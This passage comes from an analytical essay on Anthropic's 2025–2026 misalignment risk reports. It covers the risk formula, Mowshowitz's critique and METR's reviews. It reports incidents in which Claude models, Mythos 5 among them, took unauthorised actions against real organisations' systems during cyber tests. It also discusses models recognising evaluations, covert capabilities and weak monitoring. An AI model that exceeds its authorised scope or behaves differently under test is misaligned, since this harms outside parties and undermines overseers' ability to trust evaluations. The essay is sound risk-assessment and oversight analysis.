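The total rises twentyfold, even though no single factor rises more than tenfold, because the same mistake raises two factors in every row. If there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, the weighted average is about 17 in 100,000, which moves the risk from very low to low on the scale above, the same change that Anthropic made. If the chance is 30%, which many people would still call unlikely, the average is about 40 in 100,000.

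An analyst who allowed for the 10% separately in each factor and then multiplied the factors would get about 11 in 100,000. This is too low because the bad values tend to occur together, just as a skilled attacker tends to have a high success rate at each step of an attack.

Mowshowitz raises a related objection to Anthropic's claim that it would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment (Claim 6). If such misalignment exists, it has already got through training, testing and early internal use unrecognised. The last factor in the formula should therefore be the chance of preventing harm given that those checks have failed, and Mowshowitz thinks this chance is low. Anthropic makes only a weak claim here and relies more on such misalignment not existing.

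The argument behind Claim 5 is stronger. Anthropic reasons that most of the harms would take many attempts, that monitoring would cover many of those attempts, and that staff would notice at least one and could then correct the problem. Repetition helped the attackers in earlier examples, but here it makes detection more likely. If staff independently have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, they have a 99.4% chance of noticing at least one in 100. Anthropic addresses irreversible harms in a separate argument, because noticing those afterwards would be too late.

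Anthropic lists four limitations of its own analysis:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.
- Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- Models might recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

The first doubt would affect nearly every claim, and the third is a reason to distrust the tests behind Claims 1, 3 and 4 at once. The four doubts therefore can't be treated as small, separate deductions from the total. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the chapter. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that a developer who knows what its alignment tests measure may end up training models to do well on them. The objection is sensible, but Jackson and colleagues' warning about circularity applies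 to a favourable review from Claude.

### Everything that is not on the list

Claim 7 is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. If it is false, the other seven claims put no limit on the second term of the total. Anthropic defends the claim by saying that it thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, found only these eight pathways, and has an argument for each.

Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful but too weak to support this conclusion. A developer that names eight dangers and then prepares for those eight learns little about a ninth. Anthropic would have better evidence if it had settled on its safeguards first and then checked them against a new list, much as researchers test a model on data kept out of its training.

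Anthropic's definition of misalignment also affects what the list can contain. The February *Risk Report* (2026) counted harm that a model causes inadvertently, and gave "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations as one cause. The August chapter excludes honest mistakes. Mowshowitz considers this a serious gap, and cites failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Mowshowitz thinks most of the harm there was incidental to what the AI was trying to do. The August rating therefore covers a somewhat narrower danger than the February one, so the increase from very low to low may understate how much Anthropic's view has changed.

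The incidents that made Anthropic more cautious happened in cybersecurity tests, which none of the eight pathways describes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. All four cases occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so they may be better evidence of one shared mistake than of how often such incidents happen.

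Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. It missed the fourth because its search left out a set of transcripts that also turned out to have internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found the same four cases and no others as bad. That is reassuring, but four is a small number, and a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time.

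Another incident came too late for the August analysis. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking exercise. Anthropic published its risk report ten days later and acknowledged that it had not reviewed the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The testers had deliberately turned on internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic normally puts on its public models were off, so this figure is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. It is relevant to the first row of the table because it makes known misalignment look more common, though it doesn't show that this misalignment leads to catastrophe.

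### How the rating rose

Anthropic's first attempt was a pilot in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's deployed models to be very low but not fully negligible. They made three main claims, but Anthropic (2025) did not consider these enough by themselves, so the team also examined each pathway to harm separately. Bowman (2025) said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that the work took six months and required information from hundreds of people.

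Bowman also described the three usual arguments that a model is safe: it doesn't want to do the harm, it can't, or safeguards would stop it. None was adequate for current models, which could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. The August formula can be read as a response to this, since its three factors correspond roughly to the three arguments. Multiplying them lets three incomplete arguments support a stronger conclusion. As with a chatbot's safeguards, the gain depends on whether the arguments could fail for the same reason.

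| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The April rating shows how coarse the scale is. Anthropic believed the risk had gone up and that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, but the rating stayed at "very low" with a note attached. If each rating covers a tenfold range, the risk could rise almost tenfold before the rating has to change.

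The February report covered four categories of danger. Anthropic rated sabotage and known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", automated research as very low, and new types of weapons as low with substantial uncertainty. In its summary, the company wrote that the risks were low "for each" category and that its work therefore passed a cost-benefit test for society, but it reached this decision without adding up the risks. The categories also overlap, because Anthropic's main concern about sabotage was that it could make the other catastrophes more likely. The rating for sabotage therefore depends on how large the other risks are. For example, if sabotage raised the chance of a catastrophe by half, it would add one percentage point to a 2% risk and five to a 10% risk.

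One February rating has already proved too low. Anthropic had counted classifiers that block help with biological weapons among its safeguards, but they were not running on 133 million contractor conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August, Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic revised the rating from very low to low. More careful reasoning about the classifiers' miss rate would not have caught this, because the miss rate for those conversations was 100%.

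### What METR agreed with

METR, which had also reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, published its review of the August report's misalignment chapter on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and ran no tests of their own for it. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

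The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe in these ways, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. After seeing material that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

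Two analysts can agree on an overall risk while disagreeing about the probabilities multiplied to get it. Suppose one gives a 0.5% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that it could then cause a catastrophe, and a 40% chance that nobody would stop it. Another gives 20%, 0.0125% and 80%. Both get 2 in 100,000. Now suppose a new model is capable enough to raise the chance that it could cause a catastrophe to 50%. The first analyst's estimate rises to 0.1%, and the second's to 8%. METR's reasons are closer to the second analyst's, so its agreement about the July models provides little reassurance about their successors. Anthropic's own rating also covers only present models.

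Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This criticism is damaging because a "low" rating is informative only to the extent that a dangerous model would have received a different one. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's process would rate the risk as low 90% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 14%.

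In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February chapter on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement instead on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

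For the August chapter on the same subject, METR had much better access, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November and again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic had concluded that the July models had not crossed its early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation, but METR thought they plausibly might have.

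These reviews are worth more than another reading by Anthropic's staff, but they are not independent measurements of the risk. A reviewer who works only from the company's report can find bad reasoning in it but is much less likely to find a fact the company missed. A reviewer with better access may be unable to publish the evidence behind its conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic no longer had a veto, and METR could say where redactions had affected its findings. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Outside readers can learn METR's interpretation but can't check whether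 they would have reached the same one.
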